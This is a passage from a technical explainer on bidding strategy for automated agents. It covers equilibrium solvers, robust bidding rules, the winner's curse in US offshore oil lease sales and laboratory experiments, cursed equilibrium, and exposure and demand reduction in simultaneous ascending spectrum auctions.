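| Fictitious play on the grid | 12–13 seconds | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Neural pseudogradient ascent | 15 minutes | 0.2% | 0.018 |

Bids can be inaccurate even when they lose little profit. In a second-price test with a common value, one of the grid methods lost almost no profit, but its bids were off by an average of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors were concentrated among bidders with low signals, who rarely win and so lose little by bidding badly.

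The grid method also has two theoretical guarantees for single-item auctions. If it settles on one bid for each value, that strategy is an equilibrium of the game on the grid. An equilibrium on the grid is close to an equilibrium of the original auction, with an extra error that shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. Neither guarantee ensures that the method will settle.

Heymann and Mertikopoulos showed that fictitious play works with correlated values. In the coin-toss example, with values up to 1, no bidder could gain more than about 0.00001 by deviating. The possible gains were also small on 20 randomly generated auctions with correlated values. Both research groups got better results by changing the tie rule so that nobody wins when the highest bids are equal. The programs therefore solve a slightly different auction from the one their users will enter, though Heymann and Mertikopoulos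 expect the effect to be small in many cases.

Other work extends these methods beyond single sales. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) applies the neural method to package bids, and *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) covers sales held in stages.

A designer who uses a solver to produce a bidding rule must supply the distribution of the rivals' values and assume that the rivals will play equilibrium too. Even without those assumptions, a designer can use the measure of loss to see how much more profit any bidding agent could have earned against any set of opponents.

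### Why the learning settles

These solvers work surprisingly well. Learning programs that play against each other often cycle through strategies instead of converging, and the standard conditions that would rule this out do not hold in first-price auctions.

No-regret learning gives a weaker guarantee. A learner's regret is how much more the best fixed rule would have earned in hindsight than the learner did. If every bidder's average regret shrinks to zero, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, it is as if a mediator privately recommends a bid to each bidder, and no bidder gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always make some fixed bid instead.

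This condition allows some strange outcomes. Suppose two bidders both value an item at 100. A mediator draws a single number between 0 and 63.2 and tells both to bid it, and a coin toss decides who wins. The chance of drawing *b* or less is 36.8/(100 − *b*). Bidders who obey earn 36.8 each on average. A bidder who instead always bids some fixed *b* in that range wins with probability 36.8/(100 − *b*) and makes 100 − *b* when it wins, so it also averages 36.8. Neither bidder gains by ignoring the mediator, yet the seller receives only 26.4 on average.

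The arrangement fails if bidders can react to what the mediator tells them. A bidder told to bid 30 knows that its rival will also bid 30, and would rather bid 31 and win for certain. In a correlated equilibrium, no bidder gains by changing its bid after hearing the recommendation. Learners reach this stricter kind of equilibrium if they have no swap regret, meaning they could not have done better by replacing every bid of 30 with 31, or by making any other such substitution. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, proved that when such learners meet repeatedly with fixed values, the seller's average revenue comes close to the second-highest value. The number of rounds in their guarantee grows with the fifth power of the number of allowed bids, although the learners converged faster in experiments.

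Fu and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions*, suggest that platforms that bid for many advertisers could act as the mediator by recommending bids to them. They show that a moderate sample of bidders' values is enough to find recommendations that bidders would want to follow.

The solvers of Bichler's group use simple learning rules that guarantee only a coarse equilibrium, which is weaker than an ordinary one. Earlier work had shown that in first-price auctions, the set of coarse equilibria shrinks to the ordinary one for some distributions in which low values are more common than high ones. For some in which high values are more common, the set stays large however fine the grid, and includes outcomes far from the ordinary equilibrium. The solvers find the ordinary equilibrium in these cases too, so the guarantee only partly explains their success.

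Bürgermeister and colleagues offer an explanation for learners that use projected gradient ascent, which shifts probability toward better bids in small steps. Over time, such a learner does at least as well as it would have under any change from a certain class. Each of these changes moves probability from one bid to another at a rate with two parts, a pull toward the new bid and an exchange between the two bids that is equally strong in both directions. The class includes always making the same bid, but not replacing 30 with 31 and changing nothing else. The average play of gradient learners therefore approaches a set between the correlated and the coarse correlated equilibria, which they call semicoarse.

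The semicoarse set is small enough to be useful. For two-bidder auctions, the researchers computed how far its most distant member is from the ordinary equilibrium as they refined the grid. In one case, where high values are more common and the coarse set stays large, the squared distance fell roughly in proportion to the grid spacing. With 30 steps, the finest grid for which the paper reports a running time, the most distant outcome was still about 6 away on a scale of 0 to 100.

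This evidence is numerical. The proof covers only the average behavior of learners that know their exact expected profits, not that of learners that estimate them from sampled auctions. The set also shrinks slowly when values are heavily concentrated at the top.

### Bidding without a known distribution

Computing an equilibrium bid, by formula or solver, requires a distribution of the rivals' values. Kasberger and Schlag (2022), in *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, asked 35 auction economists and nine consultants how they approach such auctions, and 27 replied. Most said that the theory had helped them think about issues such as shading and the number of rivals. About a fifth called the theory more or less useless in practice, and only one respondent suggested working out the equilibrium.

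Kasberger and Schlag's alternative considers every pattern of rival bids that a bidder can't rule out. For each pattern, they compare the profit from a given bid with the profit from the best bid against that pattern. The difference is the bid's loss, and they choose the bid whose largest possible loss is smallest.

Suppose a bidder with a value of 60 cannot rule out any rival bid. If it bids *b* and its rivals bid zero, it could have won for almost nothing, so it overpays by *b*. If the best rival bid is just above *b*, it could have won by bidding slightly more, so it misses a profit of 60 − *b*. A bid of 30 makes these two losses equal, which keeps the larger one as small as possible. If the bidder is sure that the highest rival bid will be at least *L*, the same argument gives a bid halfway between *L* and its value. With *L* at 20, it would bid 40.

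The bid under this halfway rule does not depend on the number of rivals. A second rule takes that number into account by assuming that each rival has at least a 15 percent chance of bidding independently, at a random point between *L* and the bidder's own value. The rest of the time the rivals may do anything, including acting together. With two rivals, a value of 60 and *L* at zero, this rule gives a bid of about 35. Against rivals who play equilibrium, a bid of 35 earns about 6.9 on average, compared with 7.2 for the equilibrium bid of 40.

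Real bidders often do not play equilibrium, so Kasberger and Schlag tested the rules against recorded bids. The bids came from 159 timber auctions among logging companies and from the first round of a laboratory experiment in which a bidder with generally low values faced one with generally high values. The table shows the average loss as a percentage of the most the bidder could conceivably have earned, which is its value minus the lowest bid it considers possible.

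| Bids | Laboratory, value distributions known | Laboratory, distributions unknown | Timber auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bidders | 13.2% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| Equilibrium | 4.2% | – | 1.2% |
| Halfway rule | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 15 percent rule | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

The 15 percent rule did slightly better than equilibrium bidding in both comparisons and needed much less information. Calculating the equilibrium bids for timber required value distributions estimated from other auctions, some held later. Equilibrium bids are also calculated on the assumption that rivals bid in equilibrium, but the laboratory participants mostly bid too much and the loggers too little. Kasberger and Schlag could not report equilibrium bids for timber auctions that included sawmills as well as loggers, because no formula covers such unequal bidders.

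The evidence is limited because the loggers' true values are unknown, and the economists estimated them from ascending auctions of similar timber. They chose 15 percent by judgment, but before looking at the data, and anything between 10 and 20 percent would have done about as well in the timber auctions. The theoretical guarantee is also much weaker than the results. With only one rival, the rule could lose about 41 percent in the worst case.

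*Prior-Independent Bidding Strategies for First-Price Auctions* (2025) gives an efficient procedure for finding the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret. Gretschko and Mass (2024) assume in *Worst-Case Equilibria in First-Price Auctions* that bidders know only the average of their rivals' values, and find an equilibrium in which every bidder plans for the worst case.

The 15 percent rule is a sensible default for an agent with no bidding records, and it matters most when there are few rivals. In the timber data, it performed about as well as equilibrium bidding once there were ten or more bidders, because competition pushed every sensible bid close to the bidder's value. Only the halfway rule still fell behind, because it shades bids as much against ten rivals as against one.

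## Offshore oil leases and the winner's curse

The equilibrium formula and the 15 percent rule both start from a value that the bidder knows. An offshore oil lease has a common value, but the companies bidding for it can only estimate that value, and the winner has usually estimated too high. Each company therefore has to correct its estimate before deciding how much to shade its bid.

Since 1954 the US government has sold the right to drill on offshore tracts, typically about 5,000 acres each, in first-price sealed-bid auctions. Companies may not drill exploratory wells before the sale, so they rely on seismic surveys. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, describe how several companies usually split the roughly $12 million cost of surveying an area of about 50 tracts, then interpret the data separately. Their interpretations differ so much that they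 often want different tracts. Only 39% of the tracts that attracted bids between 1954 and 1979 were productive.

### The engineers' explanation

In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining won almost everything it bid on at one Gulf of Mexico sale, and paying for it strained the company's budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked there, told the story to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. The company's researchers started from Friedman's bidding method, which contained an error but did tell them to bid below their estimates. By the next sale, however, geologists had lowered the odds of success and geophysicists had shrunk the expected deposits. The researchers then took off another 30 percent or so, and the company bought nothing.

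Friedman's formula treats the item's value as independent of whether the bidder wins, which is wrong for an oil lease.

Capen and his colleagues Robert Clapp and William Campbell published their explanation in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). They reported that, leaving aside the years before 1950 when land was cheap, the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union". They argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, so its estimates can be right on average for all the tracts it bids on but too high for the ones it wins. They called this the winner's curse. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) gave a formal model in which the same thing happens under much more general conditions.

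The bids showed how much companies disagreed. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, repeats the engineers' figures for a 1969 sale in Alaska, where the winning bids added up to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million. Thaler also separates two meanings of the curse, one in which the winner loses money and another in which it makes a smaller profit than it expected.

### How much the winner overestimates

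Suppose a tract is worth the same unknown amount to every company, and each company's signal equals that amount plus an independent error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −$12 million and +$12 million. Each error averages zero, but the highest of *n* errors lies, on average, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way from the bottom of that range to the top. The highest error therefore averages $7.2 million with four bidders and $9 million with seven.

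If *e* is the largest possible error, the highest signal is too high by *e*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) on average. The last column of the table shows what the winner earns if every company bids 8 below its signal.

| Bidders | Average error of the highest signal | Winner's average profit if all bid 8 below their signals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| 20 | 10.9 | −2.9 |

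A bidder with signal *x* should therefore value the tract at

*x* − *e*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

A bidder should value the tract at its average worth given the bidder's own signal, assuming no rival has a higher one. A company with a signal of 100 should value the tract at 92.8 if it has three rivals and at 91 if it has six. The company doesn't know when it bids that its signal is the highest, but its bid only matters if it wins, and against rivals who bid the same way it wins only when its signal is the highest.

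The formula assumes that, before the surveys, the tract was equally likely to be worth any amount over a wide range. If a company knows that most tracts in the area are worthless, a high signal is even more likely to be an overestimate, and the correction should be larger.

### The equilibrium bid

A company that bids 92.8 in this example only breaks even on average, so it should bid even less. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, worked out how much less. Their model covers private values, common values and mixtures of the two. It assumes that bidders are risk-neutral and differ only in their signals, and that these signals are affiliated, which roughly means that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely.

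Let *v(x, y)* be the average worth of the item to a bidder with signal *x* when the highest rival signal is *y*. In a second-price auction, the equilibrium strategy is

*b(x)* = *v(x, x)*

A bidder with signal *x* bids *v(x, x)*, what the item would be worth if its strongest rival had the same signal. This is an equilibrium because, if the rivals all bid this way and the strongest has signal *y*, the bidder pays *v(y, y)* when it wins. It wants to win whenever the item's value given both signals, *v(x, y)*, is greater than *v(y, y)*, which is whenever *x* is greater than *y*. Bidding *v(x, x)* makes it win in exactly those cases.

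When errors are evenly spread and the two highest signals are equal, those signals are too high by *e*(*n* − 2)/*n* on average. The second-price bid is therefore *x* − *e*(*n* − 2)/*n*, which is *x* with two bidders. If *e* = 12, it is *x* − 6 with four bidders and *x* − 8.6 with seven.

In a first-price auction, the equilibrium strategy satisfies

*b′(x)* = [*v(x, x)* − *b(x)*] × *f(x|x)*/*F(x|x)*

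Here, given that the bidder's own signal is *x*, *F(x|x)* is the chance that every rival signal is below *x*, and *f(x|x)* is the probability density of the highest rival signal at *x*. In the example, the solution is a bid of *x* − 12, except near the lowest possible values, where bids are slightly higher.

With four bidders, a company that bids *x* − 12 wins a quarter of the time, so raising its bid by 0.1 costs it 0.025 on average. The higher bid also wins an extra 1 auction in 240. In those auctions the strongest rival has almost the same signal, so the tract is worth *x* − 6 on average and the profit is 6. These extra wins add 0.025, which exactly offsets the cost.

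Unlike private-value bids, these bids do not rise with competition. Going from four bidders to seven raises the correction for the winner's curse from 7.2 to 9 and lowers the extra shading, which provides the profit, from 4.8 to 3. In the first-price auction the two changes cancel, and in the second-price auction bids fall. In AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the experimental economist Kagel similarly advised oil companies to shade their bids a little more once there are more than two or three bidders.

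### Why open bidding and published appraisals help

In an ascending auction, a bidder can learn from the prices at which others drop out. Suppose four companies have signals of 90, 96, 104 and 110, with errors of up to 12 as before. In equilibrium, the company with the lowest signal drops out at 90, revealing that signal. The other three each average 90 with their own signal and plan to stop at 93, 97 and 100. The company with the signal of 110 wins at 97. The tract's value must be within 12 of both 90 and 110, so it is between 98 and 102, and the winner makes a profit.

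The price leaves less room for profit in this format, as the table shows.

| Format | Winner's average profit, 4 bidders | Winner's average profit, 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Second-price | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Ascending | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Milgrom and Weber proved that this ranking holds in general, apart from cases where formats tie. The reason is known as the linkage principle. A winner profits from information that only it has. In a first-price auction, the price it pays depends only on its own signal. In a second-price auction, the price depends on the strongest rival's signal, and in an ascending auction, it depends on the signals of everyone who dropped out. Because the signals are related, a winner with a high signal tends to face a high price, so it profits less from its private information.

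For the same reason, a seller gains on average by committing to publish expert appraisals. Every bidder bases its bid on the assumption that its signal is the highest. That is false for all but one of them, so an accurate appraisal will usually be more favorable than the others had assumed. They raise their bids, which forces the bidder with the highest signal to raise its own.

Milgrom and Weber also note that a bidder's profit depends more on how private its information is than on how accurate it is. If two bidders have the same estimate and a third has a worse but independent one, the first two earn nothing in equilibrium, but the third may profit. A designer who buys an agent the same data feed its rivals use should expect little profit from the data.

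### The record in the Gulf

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, calculated the earnings of 1,200 leases off Louisiana and Texas that the government sold between 1954 and 1969. Of these, 1,056 were wildcat tracts, in areas where nobody had drilled, and 144 were drainage tracts, next to known deposits. The economists estimated revenue from production records, assuming constant oil prices, as companies would then have expected, and subtracted drilling costs, royalties and the winning bid.

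On this measure the companies made money, about $1.6 million per lease in 1972 dollars, though the figure leaves out the cost of surveys before the sale. Other economists, using a higher discount rate, found an average loss of $192,128 on a similar set of leases. Whether returns were poor, as Capen claimed, therefore depends partly on the accounting. The evidence that winners overestimated is stronger. If companies had won every tract they bid on at the price they offered, they would have earned an average of $3.8 million per tract, more than twice what they earned on the tracts they did win.

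Profits on wildcat tracts generally fell as the number of bidders rose, and they were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders, even though those tracts were valuable.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau then asked what each company would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by the same factor while its rivals' bids stayed the same. If a company was bidding well, its most profitable factor should be close to 1. The table shows some of the results.

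| Company | Bids | Wins | Actual profit ($ million) | Best factor | Profit at that factor ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 426 | 164 | 533 | 0.85 | 557 |
| Standard Oil of California | 398 | 125 | 196 | 0.30 | 358 |
| Gulf | 142 | 64 | 290 | 0.75 | 373 |
| Tenneco | 117 | 38 | 186 | 1.00 | 186 |
| Forest | 142 | 57 | −10 | 1.10 | 43 |
| Phillips | 128 | 33 | −91 | 0 | 0 |

For 12 of the 18 companies and groups in the study, the best factor was below 1. Texaco, which lost $374 million, should have bid only 15% as much as it did. It had chosen good tracts but overvalued them so consistently that it would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on. Forest seems simply to have been unlucky. One or two tracts could change the best factor for some companies, so the individual figures are rough.

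These results suggest that some companies failed to allow for the winner's curse, but the losses on crowded tracts may instead have arisen because a company doesn't know how many rivals have studied a tract. Suppose companies can't tell a tract with two bidders from one with seven, and always bid 8 below their signals. In the earlier table, the winner would earn 4 on the first tract and lose 1 on the second. Companies could therefore allow for the curse correctly on average and still lose money whenever unusually many rivals bid. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau considered this explanation at least as plausible as a mistake, but they could not tell from their data which was right.

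### When one bidder knows more

Drainage tracts offer a cleaner test, because the company that owns the neighboring tract has already drilled there. Neighbors won 61 of the 116 drainage tracts with an identifiable neighbor. Their profits came to 42% of the value of the tracts they won, after drilling costs. Companies without a neighboring tract roughly broke even on average. *Competitive bidding under asymmetrical information*, a separate study of Gulf drainage sales, also found that owners of adjacent leases had an information advantage and earned more.

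Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, explain why outsiders staying away could not be an equilibrium. If outsiders never bid, the neighbor would offer only the minimum price, and an outsider could profit by bidding slightly more. But if an outsider always made the same bid, the neighbor would beat it on every good tract and leave it the bad ones. Outsiders therefore have to bid unpredictably.

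Suppose the neighbor knows exactly what a tract is worth, outsiders know only that its value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and there is no minimum price. In equilibrium, the neighbor bids half the tract's value, and the highest outside bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. An outsider that bids 30 beats the neighbor only when the tract is worth less than 60, so the tracts it wins are worth 30 on average and it breaks even. The neighbor wins half the time, and its average profit across all tracts, including those it loses, is a third of the average tract value. Adding more outsiders does not change these results.

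The data fit this model well. Outsiders lost money on tracts where no neighbor bid and made money where one did, so they roughly broke even overall. The model's weak point is that 74 of the tracts had several neighbors, who should have competed away their advantage. More than one neighbor bid on only 17 of these tracts, and Hendricks and Porter suspect that the neighbors coordinated.

Companies that pool their estimates can avoid much of the curse, and joint bidding was legal for all of them until 1975. Yet only 18.6% of the bids by the twelve largest bidders were joint. According to Hendricks and colleagues, a company with a high estimate may prefer to bid against rivals who are cautious for fear of the curse rather than share the tract with them.

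### Laboratory auctions

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the true value and the number of bidders, which removes the main ambiguities in the Gulf data. In one early experiment, business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) reviews a long series of experiments that used evenly spread errors like those in the example above. Participants started with some cash, and after each auction they saw the true value and everyone's signals and bids. Over their first nine auctions, inexperienced winners lost an average of $2.57, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. About 41% of participants went bankrupt.

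In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) tested people who had already taken part in at least one common value auction experiment.

| Group size | Average profit | Profit in equilibrium | Winning bids above the break-even level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 | 19% |
| 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 54% |

Participants who had learned to make money in small groups bid more aggressively in larger ones, when they should have bid more cautiously. They seem to have learned how much to shade their bids in a familiar situation without learning why.

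One objection to the experiments was that participants could lose no more than their starting cash, which might make reckless bids worthwhile. Kagel reports simulations showing that almost everyone had enough cash to make overbidding unprofitable. Other researchers also found the winner's curse in experiments that nearly eliminated bankruptcy. Managers from construction companies did no better than students.

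Theory advises sellers to reveal information and use ascending auctions, but the winner's curse can make both reduce revenue. When Kagel and Levin announced the lowest signal, revenue rose in small groups, but by only 38% of the predicted amount. In large groups it fell by $1.79 per auction instead of rising by the predicted $1.78, because the news led overoptimistic bidders to lower their bids. Ascending auctions likewise raised less than first-price auctions from most groups of inexperienced bidders. With groups of four very experienced bidders and signal errors of up to $18, they raised $2.21 more per auction, compared with a predicted $3.96.

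### Buying a company

The same mistake can occur with only one bidder. Samuelson and Bazerman devised a problem in which a buyer makes one offer for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that matches or exceeds it. The company is worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the owner. Most people reason that it is worth $50 on average to the owner and $75 to the buyer, and offer something in between.

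An offer of $60 succeeds only if the company is worth $60 or less to its owner, which means $30 on average. It is then worth $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 per purchase on average. For any positive offer *B*, the company the buyer gets is worth only three-quarters of *B* on average, so the best offer is zero.

Thaler describes an experiment in which 69 business students played this game 20 times on a computer, with money at stake and feedback after each round. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less, and the average offer from the others rose slightly toward the end. The feedback is hard to learn from because the same offer can have different results. An offer of $60 fails and costs nothing 40% of the time, earns a profit 20% of the time and loses money 40% of the time. A program that adjusts its offers based on a few rounds would face the same noise.

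Eyster and Rabin (2005) formalized the mistake as cursed equilibrium. A cursed player correctly predicts how often others take each action and how likely each possible value is, but treats the two as unrelated. In the company game, a fully cursed buyer offers $37.50, the bid *B* that maximizes the chance of acceptance, *B*/100, times a profit of 75 − *B*. Most real offers were between $50 and $75, so cursedness can't be the whole explanation.

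The theory also predicts that offers can be too low. If the company is worth between $50 and $100 to its owner, the best offer is $100, which every owner accepts. A cursed buyer offers only $81.25 because it overlooks that a higher offer attracts better companies. In experiments with different ranges of values, buyers have made offers that were too low as well as too high.

Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, point out a tension in the equilibrium version, since people with enough experience to predict others' behavior accurately should also notice that they are losing money. Their alternative does not assume accurate predictions. It starts with every possible action and repeatedly rules out those that a cursed player would not choose under any belief about the remaining actions. If players initially give every action by others some probability, this correctly predicts whether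 offers in the company game will be too high or too low. The approach suits sales with many newcomers, where equilibrium is least plausible.

An agent may therefore face cursed rivals, against whom the equilibrium bid is not the best response. In the second-price example with four bidders, fully cursed rivals bid their signals. The agent's best response is to bid 8 below its signal instead of the equilibrium 6, because rivals who overbid leave fewer good tracts at good prices.

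### A procedure for an agent

Software can be cursed too. A program that estimates an item's value in one module and the chance of winning in another, and then multiplies the two, makes exactly the cursed player's mistake. The repair is to replace the fixed value in Friedman's formula with the average value in the cases where a given bid wins. Capen's group did this with a simulation of 20,000 trials, and an agent can do the same:

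1. Draw a true value from the range of values that such items have had.
2. Draw a number of rivals, then a signal for the agent and for each rival.
3. Turn the rivals' signals into bids, using a rule fitted to their past behavior.
4. Repeat many times, and keep the trials in which the agent's simulated signal is close to its real one.
5. For each possible bid, find how often it wins and what the item is worth on average when it does.
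6. Choose the bid with the highest average profit.

The table shows the result for an agent with a signal of 100 and three rivals who each bid 12 below their signals. The last column shows the profit an agent would expect if it always valued the item at 100.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Average value when it wins | Average profit | Profit expected if it ignores the curse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.12 | 92.0 | 0.96 | 1.93 |
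| 88 | 0.25 | 92.8 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| 92 | 0.42 | 94.1 | 0.86 | 3.33 |
| 96 | 0.58 | 95.7 | −0.19 | 2.32 |

The best bid is 88. An agent that ignores the curse would choose 92 and expect almost four times the profit it actually gets.

An agent with good records can use regression instead of simulation. It regresses the eventual value of each item it won on its own estimate and the number of bidders. The prediction then allows for the curse, but only under the bidding rule that produced those wins. If the agent bids lower, it will win a different set of items, and its designer will have to fit the regression again. Systems that bid for online advertising face the same selection problem when they predict sales from the ads they won, and language models that bid on common values need a similar correction.

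Both methods require several pieces of information, most importantly the size of the estimation errors. If an agent believes that errors go up to 8 when they go up to 12, it will subtract 4.8 instead of 7.2 against three rivals. It also needs to know how independent the errors are. If all the bidders rely on the same survey and make the same mistake, the winner is no more wrong than anyone else, and correcting for winning will not reveal the shared error.

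The number of rivals also matters, but the agent can work with a guess. If it is equally likely to face one rival or six, and everyone bids by the same rule, its signal is too high by 5.1 on average when it wins. This is less than 6.5, the midpoint between the averages for one rival and for six, because the agent wins more often against one rival. If one rival is much better informed, as on a drainage tract, the simulation needs to include that rival separately.

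The Gulf study also provides two tests for an agent already in use. The first compares the agent's average profit on items it won with what it would have earned by winning everything it bid on. A gap is normal, but if winning everything would have lost money, as it would have for Texaco, the agent's estimates are too high or it shades its bids too little. The second test multiplies all the agent's past bids by a range of factors and recalculates its profit against the same rival bids. Both tests require a market that publishes every bid and a reliable measure of what items turned out to be worth, including those that rivals won.

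Atlantic's bidding system usually recommended bidding about 30% of a lease's estimated value, depending on competition and uncertainty. The company, which became Atlantic Richfield, used the system for more than 30 years and made only one major change, replacing the simulation with direct numerical integration. Capen judged the system partly by whether it could forecast how many leases the company would win and how much it would spend. The designer of a bidding agent can check the same forecasts after every sale, without waiting years to learn what the leases were worth.

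## Simultaneous ascending auctions for related goods

A phone company bidding for radio licenses may know exactly what every combination is worth to it and still not know what to bid, because the value of one license often depends on which others it wins, and it learns which ones it has won only when the auction ends.

### The format

Governments have sold spectrum in simultaneous ascending auctions since 1994, when the US Federal Communications Commission introduced the format. Germany, Italy, Portugal and the UK have used it for 5G licenses, and Deutsche Telekom alone spent €2.17 billion in the German sale (Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux, 2023, *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with budget and eligibility constraints*).

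All the licenses are on sale at once, each at its own price. In each round, bidders can bid on as many licenses as they like, and the highest bidder on each one becomes its provisional winner. The auctioneer then announces the new prices and provisional winners. When a round passes without a new bid on any license, the whole auction closes and the provisional winners pay what they bid. A bidder who is outbid on one license can therefore switch to another. But bids are binding, so a provisional winner remains committed unless someone outbids it.

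Most of these auctions also have an activity rule, which stops bidders from waiting until the end to bid, as they do on eBay. In a simple version, the number of licenses that a bidder is leading or bidding on, called its eligibility, can never go up. A company that is active on three licenses in one round cannot be active on four in a later round.

Some countries use a clock version. The auctioneer announces one price for each group of interchangeable licenses, and bidders reply with the number they want. A group's price rises as long as bidders together want more licenses than it contains. France sold 5G spectrum this way in 2020, and Canada did in 2023.

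### The exposure problem

Goods are complements for a bidder if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, like two connecting flights. They are substitutes if one can replace another. *Bidding Strategies for Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (Wellman, Osepayshvili and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example in which two bidders see the same two goods differently.

| | Good A alone | Good B alone | Both |
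|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible bidder | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pair bidder | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Suppose both bidders bid straightforwardly. In each round, a straightforward bidder finds the set of goods that would earn it the most at current prices, and bids on those for which it does not already hold the highest bid. It does not consider how prices might change.

The flexible bidder keeps bidding on whichever good is cheaper, and the pair bidder keeps outbidding it. Eventually the pair bidder leads on A at 15 and on B at 14, which would give it a profit of 1. The flexible bidder then bids 15 for B. To get B back, the pair bidder would have to bid 16 and pay 31 in total for goods worth 30, so it stops. It still has to pay 15 for A, which is worthless to it without B. The flexible bidder gets a good worth 20 to it, although the two goods together were worth 30 to the pair bidder.

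The pair bidder's loss is an example of the exposure problem, the risk of winning only some of the goods in a set and paying more for them than they are worth without the rest. Stopping made the loss worse. If the pair bidder had continued and the flexible bidder had bid up to its full value of 20, the pair bidder would have won both goods for 21 and 20 and lost only 11, though it would have done better still by never bidding. It stopped too early because it counted the 15 it had already committed as money it could still save. Some strategies correct for this by discounting the prices of goods the bidder already leads.

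No prices could have satisfied both bidders in this example. If the two prices add up to less than 30, the pair bidder wants both goods and the flexible bidder wants one. If they add up to 30 or more, the pair bidder gains nothing by buying, and the flexible bidder wants only one good, so the other goes unsold. An auction that accepts bids on packages removes the exposure problem but introduces other difficulties.

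### When straightforward bidding works

When there is only one good, straightforward bidding is safe and means staying in until the price reaches the bidder's value. It is also an equilibrium when every bidder wants just one good and values all the goods equally.

In a third case, each good's value to a bidder doesn't depend on what else the bidder wins. Straightforward bidding is then an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, because a rival might follow a strategy such as "if you raise the price of my good, I will raise the price of yours."

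If goods are substitutes, a straightforward bidder can avoid exposure, since losing one good never makes it regret being the high bidder on another. But it may still pay too much because its own bids raise the prices it pays.

### Demand reduction

Suppose a buyer values each of two identical units at 10, and a rival wants only one unit and will pay up to 8. If the buyer bids for both units, the rival keeps bidding on the cheaper one until both cost about 8, and the buyer earns 20 − 16 = 4. If the buyer bids for only one unit and leaves the other to the rival, bidding stops almost at once. The buyer then gets its unit at a price near zero and earns about 10.

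This strategy is known as demand reduction, and whether it pays depends on the rival's limit.

| Rival's limit | Profit from taking both units | Profit from taking one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 |

### Why no general solution is known

A complete strategy for this auction must give a set of bids for every possible situation. Italy's 2018 sale of 12 licenses to five companies took 171 rounds. Pacaud and colleagues calculated that even a simplified version without activity rules has about 10³⁵ possible situations and at least 10²⁴⁷⁰ possible courses of play.

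Economists have found equilibria for special cases, such as two licenses and two bidders with known values. Wellman and colleagues concluded that no useful formula exists for the general game, and that even the best response to a simple rival strategy can be surprisingly complex. They therefore looked for strategies that work well in practice.

### Bidding on predicted prices

The pair bidder would have stayed out if it had known that the two prices would total at least 30. A price-prediction strategy uses such forecasts. In each round, the agent looks for the set of goods that would be most profitable at predicted final prices instead of current ones, and raises any prediction that the bidding has already passed. If its predictions are too low, it ends up bidding straightforwardly. If they are too high, it may give up on goods it could have bought at a profit.

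An agent can also use a probability distribution over final prices. Suppose it thinks that a good will sell for 10, 12 or 14, with equal probability, and the current price is 10. If it is not leading, it must bid at least 11, which rules out a final price of 10, so it expects to pay 13. If it is leading, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody outbids it, and continuing then costs nothing beyond the 10 it has already committed. Otherwise it expects to pay 13. The expected cost of continuing is therefore two-thirds of 13, or about 8.7.

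The agent still needs a source for its predictions. One option is to simulate many auctions between straightforward bidders and record the prices, but these will be wrong if the real bidders are also using predictions. Wellman and colleagues instead looked for a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true when every agent bids on the basis of it. They found such predictions by repetition:

1. Start with any prediction, for example that all prices are equally likely.
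2. Simulate a large number of auctions, drawing each bidder's values at random and having every bidder use the prediction.
3. Record the final prices and make them the new prediction.
4. Repeat until the recorded prices match the prediction.

One test of this procedure, with five bidders and five goods, used a million auctions per round. After six rounds, the probability that a good would sell at or below any given price was within 0.01 of the prediction. In 21 other settings, the procedure took at most 11 rounds.

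The designer must supply the distribution of the rivals' values, as with the equilibrium solvers for first-price auctions. The agents also treat the prices of different goods as independent, although those prices often rise together.

### When no self-confirming prediction exists

With the fixed values in the two-good example, the procedure never converges. If the pair bidder expects the two prices to total 30 or more, it stays out, and the flexible bidder buys one good for 1. If the low prices from that auction become the next prediction, the pair bidder enters and is exposed to a loss again.

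More generally, if a definite price prediction came true, every bidder would win exactly the goods it wanted at those prices. No prices allow this in the example, so no definite prediction is self-confirming.

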